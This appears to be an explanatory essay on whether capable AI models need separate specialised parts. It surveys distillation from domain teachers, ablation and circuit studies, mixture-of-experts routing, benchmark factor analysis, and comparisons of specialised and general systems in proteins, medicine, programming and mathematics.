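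Requests that belong to two domains are another difficulty. Upstage and Motif Technologies both send each training prompt to one teacher. Suppose the hospital's training data includes the brother's request, which is about both the quarrel and his mother's confusion. If the engineers file it under quarrels, the quarrel teacher does the correcting. If the student has learned some triage elsewhere and starts to ask about the confusion, the quarrel teacher may score that as a mistake and train it out. The router's error would then happen during training instead of at the front desk. Joint training doesn't solve this automatically, but it would at least allow the response to a single prompt to earn one reward for noticing the emergency and another for handling the quarrel kindly.

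On-policy distillation may also have less of an advantage over plain imitation than Upstage's reasoning suggests. Wang's team trained another student to copy the specialists' answers to the same number of prompts. It averaged 60.5, against 61.6 for the on-policy student. The copying student was 6 points worse in science but nearly 2 points better on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues think companies may like on-policy distillation partly because engineers can change each teacher's weight during training.

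### What the specialists have in common

All of these specialists share the same training until quite late. DeepSeek's teachers share 33 trillion tokens of pretraining, and Solar Open 2's teachers also share a round of joint reinforcement learning.

Adding two sets of weight changes makes sense only if a given weight does roughly the same job in both models. Two models that were pretrained separately might use that weight for unrelated things, so merging them this way would be unlikely to work. The success of TIES in Wang's study suggests that the specialists still used their weights in similar ways.

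The boundaries between domains are also a matter of convenience. Upstage has one teacher for code reasoning and another for agentic coding. Motif Technologies groups code with science, and long documents with knowing when not to answer. DeepSeek has separate specialists for quick and slow thinking. These lists differ more than they should if they described the natural parts of intelligence. They seem instead to group tasks that can be graded in the same way.

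Training domains separately and then combining them is therefore evidence about how to teach a model, but only weak evidence that the model needs separate competences. It fits well with the idea of one learner that must study each subject, because every company trained on every domain it cared about. Joint training fits that idea just as well, because it also includes problems from every domain. In Wu's study, performance in a domain unrelated to the others improved only as fast as training on that domain allowed.

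Goldfeder and colleagues wanted engineers to build strong specialists and coordinate them. DeepSeek, Upstage and Motif Technologies built strong specialists but then used them to train a single model for release. An obvious reason is that one model is cheaper to run than five. In the controlled studies, the combined models also did about as well as the specialists on the specialists' own subjects, so keeping the specialists separate would have improved performance little.

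## How unified a single model is, inside and in its scores

DeepSeek, Upstage and Motif Technologies each end up with one model, but a single model can still contain parts that do different work. Researchers look for such parts by altering a model's internals. They also compare scores across many models to see whether different abilities are correlated.

### Switching parts off

Neurologists have learned a lot about the brain from injuries. If a stroke patient loses her grammar but can still do arithmetic, the two abilities probably rely on different tissue. Engineers can run a similar test, called ablation, by deliberately disabling parts of a model. They set the output of chosen neurons (units that each output one number) to zero or to an average value, and check which tasks the model then fails.

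*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports ablations in six models, which nobody had designed to use separate neurons for different domains. Removing the neurons that mattered for some language tasks lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4 percent, and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 percent. Neurons for physical reasoning were less specialised. Removing them lowered performance by 16 percent within the domain and by about a quarter as much elsewhere. The kind of mistake also depended on which neurons were removed. Models without their language neurons mostly still reasoned correctly but in faulty grammar, while models without their physical-reasoning neurons reached wrong conclusions in good English.

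Ablation can be misleading, though. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) points out that working neurons seldom output exactly zero, so zeroing them gives later layers an input unlike any they had in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. A few neurons also have outputs up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and removing those can ruin the model's performance on every task. One safeguard is to ablate randomly chosen units and barely active ones for comparison, as described in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025).

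Even a selective loss doesn't prove much by itself, because the lost task may be more fragile. A double dissociation is better evidence. It occurs when damage to one part hurts task A more than task B, and damage to another part does the reverse. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a test of this with English and Chinese in 17 models. Removing Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but the full double dissociation held in only five. The result also depended on how the researchers measured a neuron's importance, so a clear division between one model's parts may depend heavily on the method used to find it.

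A stricter method looks for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do the task when the rest of the model can't help. Take the words "The keys on the cabinet", which should continue with "are", and a corrupted version, "The key on the cabinet", which should continue with "is". Researchers run the model on the original but feed every connection outside the proposed circuit the values it had for the corrupted version. If the model still prefers "are", the circuit is enough. They measure this as

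$$F = \frac{m_C - m_0}{m - m_0}$$

where $m$ is the whole model's preference for "are" on the original words, $m_0$ its preference on the corrupted ones and $m_C$ its preference in the mixed run. If these are 4, −4 and 3, the circuit recovers seven eighths of the normal behaviour.

Researchers can then compare two tasks' circuits by running one task on the other task's circuit, or by counting shared connections. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, they contain 180 distinct connections in total, so their overlap is 20/180, or 0.11.

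### How a mixture of experts routes a word

A mixture of experts, the design DeepSeek used for V4, seems to save researchers this trouble, because it comes with its parts already separated. The model handles text one token at a time. At each layer that has experts, a list of numbers, $x$, represents the token and reflects the words before it as well. The router multiplies that list by its own weights, which gives a score $h_i$ for each expert, and turns the scores into proportions:

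$$g_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}} \qquad\qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i E_i(x)$$

The layer runs only the experts with the highest proportions, the set $T$. Its output $y$ is the sum of their outputs $E_i(x)$, each multiplied by that expert's proportion.

Say a layer has four experts and uses two per token, and the word "dose" gets scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The proportions are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer runs the first two experts and adds 0.64 of the first's output to 0.24 of the second's. Some models rescale these two proportions so that they add up to 1. The next layer repeats the procedure with its own router and experts. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that such a model can use as little as 2 to 15 percent of its weights on each token, which is why companies like the design.

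Nothing in this procedure refers to subjects. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) shows that tokens with similar lists of numbers must get similar experts, because the router is only a multiplication. In one model from the paper, the word "apple" went to largely the same experts in the first layer whether it appeared in everyday text or in code. The choices differed more in later layers, where the list reflects more of the context.

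Training also discourages experts from specialising by subject. Without correction, routers tend to send nearly everything to a few experts, so engineers usually add a penalty for uneven use. If a small batch of training text is mostly about medicine, the penalty pushes the router to spread medical words across all the experts.

### What the experts specialise in

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, labelled hundreds of experts in three models. For each expert, they took the 20 passages where it changed the model's internal state most and had a language model describe in one sentence what the expert does. A scoring model then used the description to pick out other passages where the expert was active, and most descriptions worked well for this.

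The experts' jobs were narrow. One closed brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Another continued chemical names after endings such as "-amine", and another responded to the administrative geography of Iran. A few came closer to covering a subject, such as one active mostly in patents and legal documents. When the team wrote new sentences to trigger particular experts, the intended expert was usually among the top eight contributors to the predicted word. When sentences were meant for other experts, the router didn't choose a given expert in 80 percent of cases.

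Lasy and colleagues found instead that each expert covers many unrelated topics, though fewer than chance would predict. They split each model's activity into features that each respond to something specific, and took the 20 that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert. Then they sorted the features by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert in one subject should have all 20 features in one group, while 20 features picked at random would fall into about 17. The actual averages were 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. Combining unrelated topics in one expert may be efficient because they rarely come up together. Drug doses and chess openings, for example, would interfere with each other less than two branches of medicine would.

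Both teams studied OLMoE-1B-7B, so it is a little odd that its experts should have one job each and also eleven topics. The findings may differ because Herbst's team looked at the passages where an expert had its largest effect, while Lasy's team looked at what gets an expert chosen. An expert might do one thing strongly and a dozen others weakly.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts instead. They scored each neuron by its contribution to the layer's output on text from one domain, such as mathematics, medicine, code or Chinese text, and kept the top 6.25 percent. Across six models, two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 percent. Random choices would share about 6 percent. Neurons therefore do specialise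 by domain, but each domain's neurons are spread across many experts, alongside neurons for other domains. An expert can hold more than its share of the medical neurons and still process a lot of other text. That would explain why researchers who asked which expert handles medicine kept getting unclear answers.

Some of the apparent differences between domains here are differences in format. Zhou and colleagues also compared multiple-choice questions with free writing on the same kind of content. Averaged over several cut-offs, the two formats shared only 35 percent of their top neurons, while samples in the same format shared more than 60 percent. A hospital that used multiple-choice questions to find a model's "triage part" might therefore have found, in large part, neurons tied to the multiple-choice format.

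Their measurements during training fit the evidence on transfer. The ranking of neurons by importance kept changing during pretraining, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between consecutive saved versions of the model. During post-training, the correlations were at least 0.997. Some of this stability is expected because post-training changes the weights less, and the ranking doesn't show what each neuron computes. Still, if training in mathematics or logic built a large new ability, it would probably have changed the ranking more.

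### Language and reasoning

The best-known argument for separate parts is that speaking well differs from thinking well. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) distinguishes formal competence, knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, using the language to do things in the world. A model that writes "the patient are stable" lacks formal competence. If it writes "the patient has no pulse, so she can wait", the sentence is grammatical but the model lacks functional competence.

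They based the distinction on research on the brain. People have a network of brain regions that responds more to sentences than to lists of non-words, whether heard or read, in any language. According to Hanna and colleagues' summary, it doesn't respond in this way to mathematics, music or computer code. Evidence from brain injuries also supports the distinction. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) cites a 2005 study by Varley and colleagues of patients who had severely impaired grammar but could still do sums with a nested structure, such as brackets within brackets.

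*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in adults needn't have developed separately. A child might need language to learn arithmetic even if, as an adult, she could lose language and still do arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues cite experiments by Nakai and Okanoya in which the structure of arithmetic expressions affected how people processed sentences, and vice versa.

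In 2023, Mahowald and colleagues judged that models were surprisingly good at formal competence but unreliable at functional tasks, for which they often needed special fine-tuning or outside tools. They suggested that a model would need both formal and functional competence to use language as people do, and that this might require mechanisms specialised for formal competence.

Models have since become much better at reasoning, and the leading ones no longer fit the description "good with words but bad at thinking in general." But the improvement came largely from the intensive post-training that Hanna and colleagues mention, and Mahowald and colleagues would have expected it to require special training.

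It is less clear whether language and reasoning use separate parts of a model. Hanna and colleagues found circuits in five models for five formal tasks, such as making verbs agree, and five functional ones, such as recalling capital cities. A formal circuit and a functional one typically overlapped by 0.11, and two formal circuits by only 0.15. Formal circuits were therefore nearly as different from each other as from functional ones, which doesn't look like a single language network. The separation was clearer when the researchers ran one task on another's circuit, because formal circuits did other formal tasks better than functional ones. The overlap figures may not show this because they count all connections equally, and a few shared connections may matter much more than the rest.

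These were base models, without the post-training that has improved reasoning so much. They already had some separation even though they reasoned worse, so good reasoning must need more than separation.

Kisako and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison with arithmetic. They gave five models an expression such as 2 × 1 + 3 and asked them either to calculate it or to spell it out in words. The models used different circuits for the two tasks, even though the symbols were the same. They used similar circuits to calculate from digits and from number words, so the circuit seems to depend on the task rather than the notation. The researchers also asked the models which part of 6 + 2 × 5 to work out first, and which word is the head of the lowest phrase in "many students study". Both tasks require finding structure, but neither circuit could do the other's task.

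This is good evidence that arithmetic and grammar are largely separate in these models, which had at most 8 billion weights. It may not be evidence of a division like the one in humans, though. The circuit for deciding what to calculate first also differed from the circuit for calculating, and Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models do arithmetic with a collection of shortcuts. If so, the separation from grammar could come from the strange way the models do arithmetic.

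Comparisons with brain recordings give some further support for treating formal competence as separate. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) describes a model that began writing well-formed prose somewhere between 5 and 13 billion tokens into its training. In the same period, its activity began to predict activity in the left side of the brain better than in the right, but its scores in mathematics and common sense didn't jump in the same way. Different languages also share parts of a model. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), removing a core that several languages share weakened the match between six models and the brains of English, Chinese and French speakers.

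### Two directions for logic

The activity in one layer of a model is a point in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) searched for the fewest directions in that space that would still let a model judge whether an argument is valid. An example of an invalid argument is "If the desk is cool, then it is pink. The desk is pink. Therefore, the desk is cool."

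Two directions at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B, were enough for judging arguments. When the researchers kept the activity along those directions and replaced everything else with its average, the models still judged arguments well but did much worse at factual knowledge, memory and multiplication. When they removed only those directions, the models still did well on those other tasks, but their logic fell to about chance. The effects also appeared with arguments made of nonsense words, and they weren't just due to the answer format, since other tasks used the same labels.

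Kean and Boix-Adsera take this as a sign of core machinery for logic. That seems too strong. The experiment may instead have found where the model stores its answer, because a single direction can hold an answer but hardly a process of reasoning. The layers before the cut ran normally, so the model could have worked out whether the argument was valid using parts it shares with other tasks, then passed the answer along in one or two directions. The paper's own results fit this reading. Earlier layers needed more directions, and by layer 21 of Qwen a simple classifier could already read the argument's validity from the model's activity almost perfectly.

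### Faculties that serve every subject

The philosopher Cameron Buckner proposes dividing the mind into modules for faculties, such as memory and attention, that serve every domain. On his view, the hospital's model needs a part that keeps the mother's symptoms available while the conversation moves on to who will drive her home, and the same part would hold the intermediate results of a staffing calculation. The model would not need separate parts for triage and quarrels.

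If Buckner is right, the effect of damage on a task should depend on what the task demands rather than its subject. Breaking the memory part should ruin long calculations and long conversations but spare short ones. Ablation studies could easily miss this pattern because they tend to group tasks by domain in advance.

Some evidence does favour shared faculties. The human brain has what neuroscientists call the multiple-demand network, which is active in many kinds of difficult task. Kean and Boix-Adsera describe work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who found a small set of representations in a language model that it can put into words and uses for flexible reasoning. The model can parse text and make routine inferences without them. This sounds much more like a workspace for every subject than like a competence in any one of them. (The "attention" in a language model's design is weaker evidence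 than its name suggests, since it is an operation for moving information between words.)

Faculties and domain-specific neurons could exist side by side, and the current measurements suggest that they do.

### One factor across many benchmarks

Researchers can also compare models' scores without examining their internals. They treat each benchmark as a mental test and each model as a test-taker, then look for a general factor like the one in people's test scores. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) rightly calls this analogy "mathematical (rather than cognitive)".

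A general factor accounts for most of the variation in models' benchmark results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a study by Ilić and Gignac in which it accounted for 65.6 percent. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75 percent across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In people, a general factor explains about half of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure for models at 90 percent, but it covers only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also gives 0.42 as the lowest correlation between benchmarks but reports one of 0.04 elsewhere, so its 90 percent figure deserves little weight.

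The differences in scores that the general factor doesn't explain mostly concern knowledge. Ilić and Gignac found a second factor that combined reading and writing with knowledge of particular domains. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that scores on two benchmarks of difficult knowledge, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, correlated more strongly than the general factor predicted. An earlier analysis of 29 models found a factor for language modelling (simply predicting text), which fits loosely with Mahowald's idea that fluency is a separate ability.

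Factor analysis can only find differences that its tests reveal. All ten benchmarks in the 156-model study correlated strongly with the general factor, and the researchers saw this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Scores on a test of advice to quarrelling siblings might correlate less strongly with the general factor.

### More of everything

The factor might also have a dull explanation. Developers who spend more on computing and data usually get a model that is better at everything, and this would produce a general factor even if no two abilities had anything in common inside the model. Let a model's mathematics score be $s + e_1$ and its triage score $s + e_2$, where $s$ depends on how much its developer spent and the two $e$ terms are independent. If $s$ has variance $V_s$ and each $e$ has variance $V_e$, the correlation between the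 scores is

$$r = \frac{V_s}{V_s + V_e}$$

With $V_s = 9$ and $V_e = 1$, the correlation is 0.9. Among models whose developers all spent the same, $V_s$ is zero and so is the correlation. Similarly, children's height and vocabulary correlate strongly in a group aged 4 to 16, but hardly at all in a class of ten-year-olds.

The Scots in the education study were all about the same age, but these samples mix models of very different sizes, which is like mixing children of different ages. In Qwen2.5 alone, the largest model has 144 times as many weights as the smallest.

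In Ilić and Gignac's data, model size explained only 25 percent of the general factor. A defender of the factor could argue that the rest reflects a general ability, but it could also reflect differences in training data and post-training, which the number of weights doesn't measure. A small recent model may have had far more text and better post-training than a large old one.

Training experiments are more informative, because they change one thing at a time. If training raised a single general ability, it should raise every score in proportion, which is the test Ritchie and colleagues applied to the Scots. But when Yang's team trained a small model on logic problems, it improved enormously at logic and very little at other kinds of puzzle. Logic had more room to improve, but the gains were so uneven that the general factor probably reflects how companies build models more than how abilities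 fit together inside them.

### One number or ten

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. New models often aren't run on old benchmarks, and the index makes it possible to compare models that were tested on different ones. But using a single scale means assuming that the benchmarks mostly measure one dimension, so the index can't be evidence that they do. It can also hide differences that matter to a buyer such as a hospital. If two tests are equally difficult, a model that scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in triage would get about the same index number as one that scores 70 in both.

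Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed a ten-part profile in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). The parts come from a theory of human cognitive abilities and count equally towards a total. Some are close to subjects, such as mathematics, and others are closer to Buckner's faculties, such as working memory and the storage of long-term memories. A model that scored 95 on nine parts and zero on storing new memories would average 85.5, but the staff would have to explain the ward to it again every morning. The profile would show that gap, while the average alone would not.

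The ten parts come from a theory of human abilities that psychologists developed largely by studying how people's test scores correlate. A model's abilities may divide differently. For example, a model might have a part for closing LaTeX brackets, which the human brain, as far as anyone knows, does not have.

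## Whether specialised systems still outperform general ones

A ten-part profile compares general models with one another, but a hospital buying software also needs to know how they compare with a system built for one job. If broad ability requires separate competences, specialised systems should keep outperforming general ones in their own fields, as Goldfeder and colleagues predict.

Hardly any published comparisons between specialised and general systems are fair. One side usually has more computing power, better tools or data that the other lacked, and companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used to build a model. So a specialised system can perform worse than a much larger general model even if specialising improved it a lot.

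### Proteins

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of what specialising can achieve is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shape that a protein, a chain of amino acids, folds into. AlphaFold lines up the protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms. If the amino acids at two positions tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.

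Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, gave the same kind of task to leading chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They asked each model for the position of every residue in 180 proteins, and scored the answers with a standard measure:

$$\text{TM} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{1}{1+(d_i/d_0)^2}$$

Here $L$ is the number of residues, $d_i$ is the distance between the predicted and real positions of residue $i$, and $d_0$ is a yardstick that grows with the length of the protein. A residue in exactly the right place contributes 1, one that is off by $d_0$ contributes a half, and one that is off by three times $d_0$ contributes a tenth. The average is therefore 1 for a perfect prediction. These are the results on three sets of 60 proteins:

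| System | FoldBench | CASP16 | Early 2025 structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chain | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| Best chat model on each set | 0.213 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| ESMFold, a folding program | 0.841 | 0.750 | 0.902 |

The chat models barely beat a chain that follows a random path. They had no tools, but ESMFold also worked from the sequence alone, without the related sequences that AlphaFold uses. The chat models almost certainly took far more computing power to train, but ESMFold had the advantage of learning from proteins rather than mostly from text.

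Some of ESMFold's success could come from having been trained on similar proteins. On the full set of early 2025 structures, copying the most similar protein in a training collection scores 0.844. On the full CASP16 set, however, copying scores 0.469 while ESMFold scores 0.762, so it can do more than copy.

Asking a chat model to write out hundreds of coordinates is also a poor way to test what it has learned about protein structure. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (Mungall and Joachimiak, 2026) instead had models name pairs of residues that are far apart on the chain but touch in the folded protein. On 12 proteins with no close relative among earlier published structures, 19 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's pairs were right, compared with 2 percent by chance. Claude Fable 5.2 got 37 percent. Opus 5.5's coordinates in Liu's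 test were nearly random, so that test understated what the model had learned.

General models also did well when asked whether an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a reaction) still worked after a change to one amino acid. Fable 5.2 classified only 3 of 58 enzymes as still active after Mungall and Joachimiak altered an amino acid needed for the reaction, but all 58 as active after they made the same kind of change elsewhere in the enzyme. Mungall and Joachimiak didn't test the altered enzymes in a laboratory or compare the models with specialised tools.

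They describe two other studies that compared general models with specialised ones. Tu and Chen found that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could predict the next residue in a sequence about as well as dedicated protein language models. When Mungall and Joachimiak repeated part of this test, Fable 5.2 got at most 41 percent right, against a published 59 percent on the same questions, though it still did much better on real sequences than on shuffled ones. The other study, PG-LLM, had 13 general models without tools rank altered proteins by how well they would work. The best model beat most specialist programs that use only the sequence, but not the leading specialist.

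Specialised systems are also still improving at this ranking task. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) describes an add-on that raised one protein model's rank correlation with laboratory results from 0.442 to 0.483.

Specialised systems do worse at answering questions about proteins in words. *LiveProteinBench* (2025) compared general models with language models adapted to protein science, and the commercial general models did better. So even within one science, which kind of system does better depends on whether the task is to predict a protein's shape or to answer questions about the protein.

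### Medicine and finance

In 2023, GPT-4 was the main competitor to specialised language models. Google had tuned Med-PaLM 2 for medicine, but Microsoft researchers soon got better results on medical exam questions from GPT-4, using elaborate prompts and no medical training. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT on a mixture of general text and its own archive of financial documents, but other researchers found that GPT-4 did better on most of the tasks they could compare. Bloomberg had documents that OpenAI lacked, but OpenAI almost certainly used far more computing power, although it never disclosed GPT-4's size or training costs.

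More recent evidence about medicine looks contradictory. *MedTextWeaver* (2026), which describes a system for editing medical texts, leaves medically tuned models out of its tests because general ones have consistently done better. It cites a 2025 study by Kim and Yoon in which GPT-4 beat two medical models, Meditron-7B and BioMistral-7B. But *Medmarks* (2026) compared six recent medical models with the general models they were built from, and found that medical training improved results on most of the health datasets.

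These comparisons test different things. The paired models in *Medmarks* share a design and earlier training, and differ mainly in the extra medical data and computing given to one model in each pair, so comparing them shows whether specialising helps a given model. Kim and Yoon compared GPT-4 with models that had only 7 billion weights, so their result shows that a large general model can beat a small specialist.

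BioMistral fits both findings. Its developers took a general model, Mistral, and continued its pretraining on medical papers. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that BioMistral outperformed other open models but lost to GPT-4. *Medmarks* predicts that medical training would improve the best general models further.

Most of these tests use written questions, which leave out much of a doctor's work, such as noticing a symptom that a relative mentions during a family quarrel. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) found no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently do better than general ones in daily practice.

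### Programming

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a specialised system with general ones. OpenAI gave its general reasoning model o1 more reinforcement learning on programming and entered the result, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It later tested o3, a newer general model, on the same six problems.

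| System | Codeforces rating | Olympiad score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1673 | |
| o1-ioi, extra programming practice only | 1807 | |
| o1-ioi, with its contest strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 (general) | 2724 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 of 600 points, so o3 would have won one and o1-ioi would have fallen well short. But o1-ioi clearly beat o1, the general model it came from. Specialising helped until a better general model appeared, much as it did for BioMistral.

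Most of the specialist's gain on Codeforces came from a human-designed contest strategy. For each part of an olympiad problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. The strategy grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. If it had submitted 50 at random, o1-ioi would have scored only 156 points. With 10,000 submissions allowed instead of 50, it would have scored 362, so it had often written a good program that the strategy failed to pick.

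For o3, OpenAI sampled only 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. During training, o3 had learned to check its work by writing a slow, simple program as well as a fast one and testing whether their outputs matched.

Both systems faced the olympiad's submission limit and could run code, and o1-ioi had many more candidate solutions to choose from. But o3 had more reinforcement learning and more recent training data, so the contest doesn't isolate the effect of being general. o3 was also "general" only in the sense that nobody designed a contest strategy for it, and it had presumably practised a great deal of programming.

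Hand-built strategies can still help. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar procedure with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, and reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*).

### Mathematics

Mathematics has followed a similar course. In 2024 two DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and one solution took three days. In 2025 general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Google had given its model extra practice at proofs, and neither company disclosed its computing costs.

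Purpose-built provers are still competitive. Harmonic's Aristotle also reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This checking is useful even when another system is just as good at finding proofs.

General models have improved a great deal since then. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent and that Epoch considered the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected errors in the problems and cut the set from 50 to 43 between the two results, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but these changes can't plausibly explain most of the gain.

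Astra's score shows that a general model can solve problems well beyond the level of school competitions. It is not evidence that Astra outperforms the provers, because FrontierMath requires answers that a program can check, while provers are built to write proofs.

### Gato and the robots

DeepMind's Gato (2022) was an early attempt at a much broader generalist. It used the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, hold conversations and stack blocks with a robot arm. It converted the data from all these tasks into sequences of tokens and learned to predict the next token. Gato did many tasks tolerably but was often worse than the best specialist. It learned most of its games and control tasks by imitating specialists that had each been trained on one task, so it still depended on separate training.

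Larger language models soon did far better at conversation and captions, while robotics researchers adopted the idea of treating movements as tokens. In *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a large group of laboratories pooled recordings from many kinds of robot. They trained the same model design twice, once on the pooled data and once on data from a single robot, then tested both versions on that robot.

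Where a laboratory had little data of its own, the model trained on many robots did better on average than the single-robot model. Where a laboratory had plenty, the pooled model did worse, but a much larger pooled model did better. This looks like the competition for capacity that Goldfeder and colleagues describe, and in this case more capacity seems to have solved it. But the larger model had also been trained on text and images from the web, so its size may not fully explain the improvement. The pooled models were also trained on more data in total, which is the main reason for pooling.

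All of these models were still robot controllers. Training on data from many robot bodies helped with controlling one body, but pooling robot recordings does not test whether adding data from other domains, such as medicine and algebra, would also help.

### What keeps a specialist ahead

Specialists might keep their lead in fields with unusual data, an exact measure of success, or little overlap with text.

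| Field | Exact measure of success | Well covered by text | Ahead in recent contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein shapes | Yes | No | Specialists |
| Ranking altered proteins | Yes | Partly | The best specialist |
| Medical questions | Mostly | Yes | Large general models |
| Contest programming | Yes | Yes | General models |
| Competition mathematics | Yes | Yes | General models and some provers |
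| Robot control | Partly | No | Models trained on many robots |

An exact measure of success doesn't seem to keep specialised systems ahead of general ones. It lets AlphaFold's developers see whether a change has helped, but it also gives developers of general models something to reward in reinforcement learning. Programming and mathematics have very exact measures, and general models caught up quickly in both.

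Unusual data and little overlap with text matter more, and they usually go together. Chat models are trained on a great deal of text about proteins, but that text rarely lists the coordinates of every residue. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025) found that older general models such as GPT-4o often did well at summarising and flexible reasoning, while specialised models kept a clear lead in predicting protein structure, modelling gene expression and aligning sequences.

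The evidence for this pattern comes from only a few fields, and the pattern may not last. If a company trained a general model on protein structures, the data would no longer be unusual for that model. The results for Fable 5.2 suggest that some models already learn a good deal from sequences, although outsiders don't know what Anthropic trained it on.

### Better, cheaper, or better supplied

A specialist can also be worth buying even if it is no better at the job. Suppose a general model handles 95 percent of a hospital's routine messages correctly at 10 cents each, and a small specialist handles 94 percent correctly at 1 cent each. On a million messages a year, the specialist saves $90,000 and makes 10,000 more mistakes. Whether the saving is worth it depends on how serious those mistakes are. Either way, the hospital's choice is not evidence about whether intelligence needs separate competences,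 especially since engineers may have trained the small model to copy the large one's answers.

Private data is another advantage that can look like a benefit of specialising. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun off from DeepMind, announced IsoDDE in February 2026. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports that IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the protein and drug combinations least like the training examples, and produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets.

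These are the company's own figures, and it hasn't released the system or the details of how it works. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals points out that Isomorphic had tried to get private structural data from drug companies, so outsiders can't tell how much the extra data helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed the rival Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his team is still making gains with public data.

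OpenDDE, an open system, has done well on similar problems. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reports that it correctly predicted 66.4 percent of the contacts between antibodies and targets in newly released structures, more than AlphaFold 3 and the other systems tested. The comparison did not include IsoDDE, and it used a much looser standard for a correct prediction than Isomorphic used for a high-quality one.

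Better data might help a general model just as much as a specialised one. To separate the effect of data from the effect of specialisation, engineers would have to give both kinds of model the same data. BloombergGPT shows that private data doesn't guarantee better performance.

### Generalists that call specialists

A general model can run a protein-folding program and read the result instead of folding proteins itself. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for hospitals, in which general language models would do the reasoning, specialist models would interpret scans and signals such as heart traces, and clinicians would take part in the decisions.

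The drawback, as Liu and colleagues point out, is that the specialist system does not use the general model's reasoning. Suppose the general model has information that a protein changes shape when a drug binds to it. If the folding program accepts only a sequence, the general model cannot pass this information on.

Liu and colleagues built Calpha to join specialised and general systems more closely. One specialist network processes the protein and passes its output to Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model. When Qwen determines that the user wants a structure, its internal activity goes straight to a second specialist network, which produces the coordinates. Qwen triggered this step in at least 95 percent of cases where the user wanted a structure, and in at most 1.4 percent of cases where the user had only asked a question.

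However, putting a general model between the two specialists hasn't improved the folding. Calpha scored 0.808, 0.635 and 0.900 on the three full sets of proteins, while the two specialists connected directly scored 0.822, 0.682 and 0.917. Both versions used the same 84,658 protein chains for this training but differed in how long they trained and which weights changed, so the language model may not have caused the gap.

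Protein training also lowered Qwen's accuracy on 350 general-knowledge and reasoning questions from 77.4 to 70.3 percent. Goldfeder and colleagues warn about this kind of negative transfer. A general model that calls a folding program instead avoids this loss because its weights don't change.

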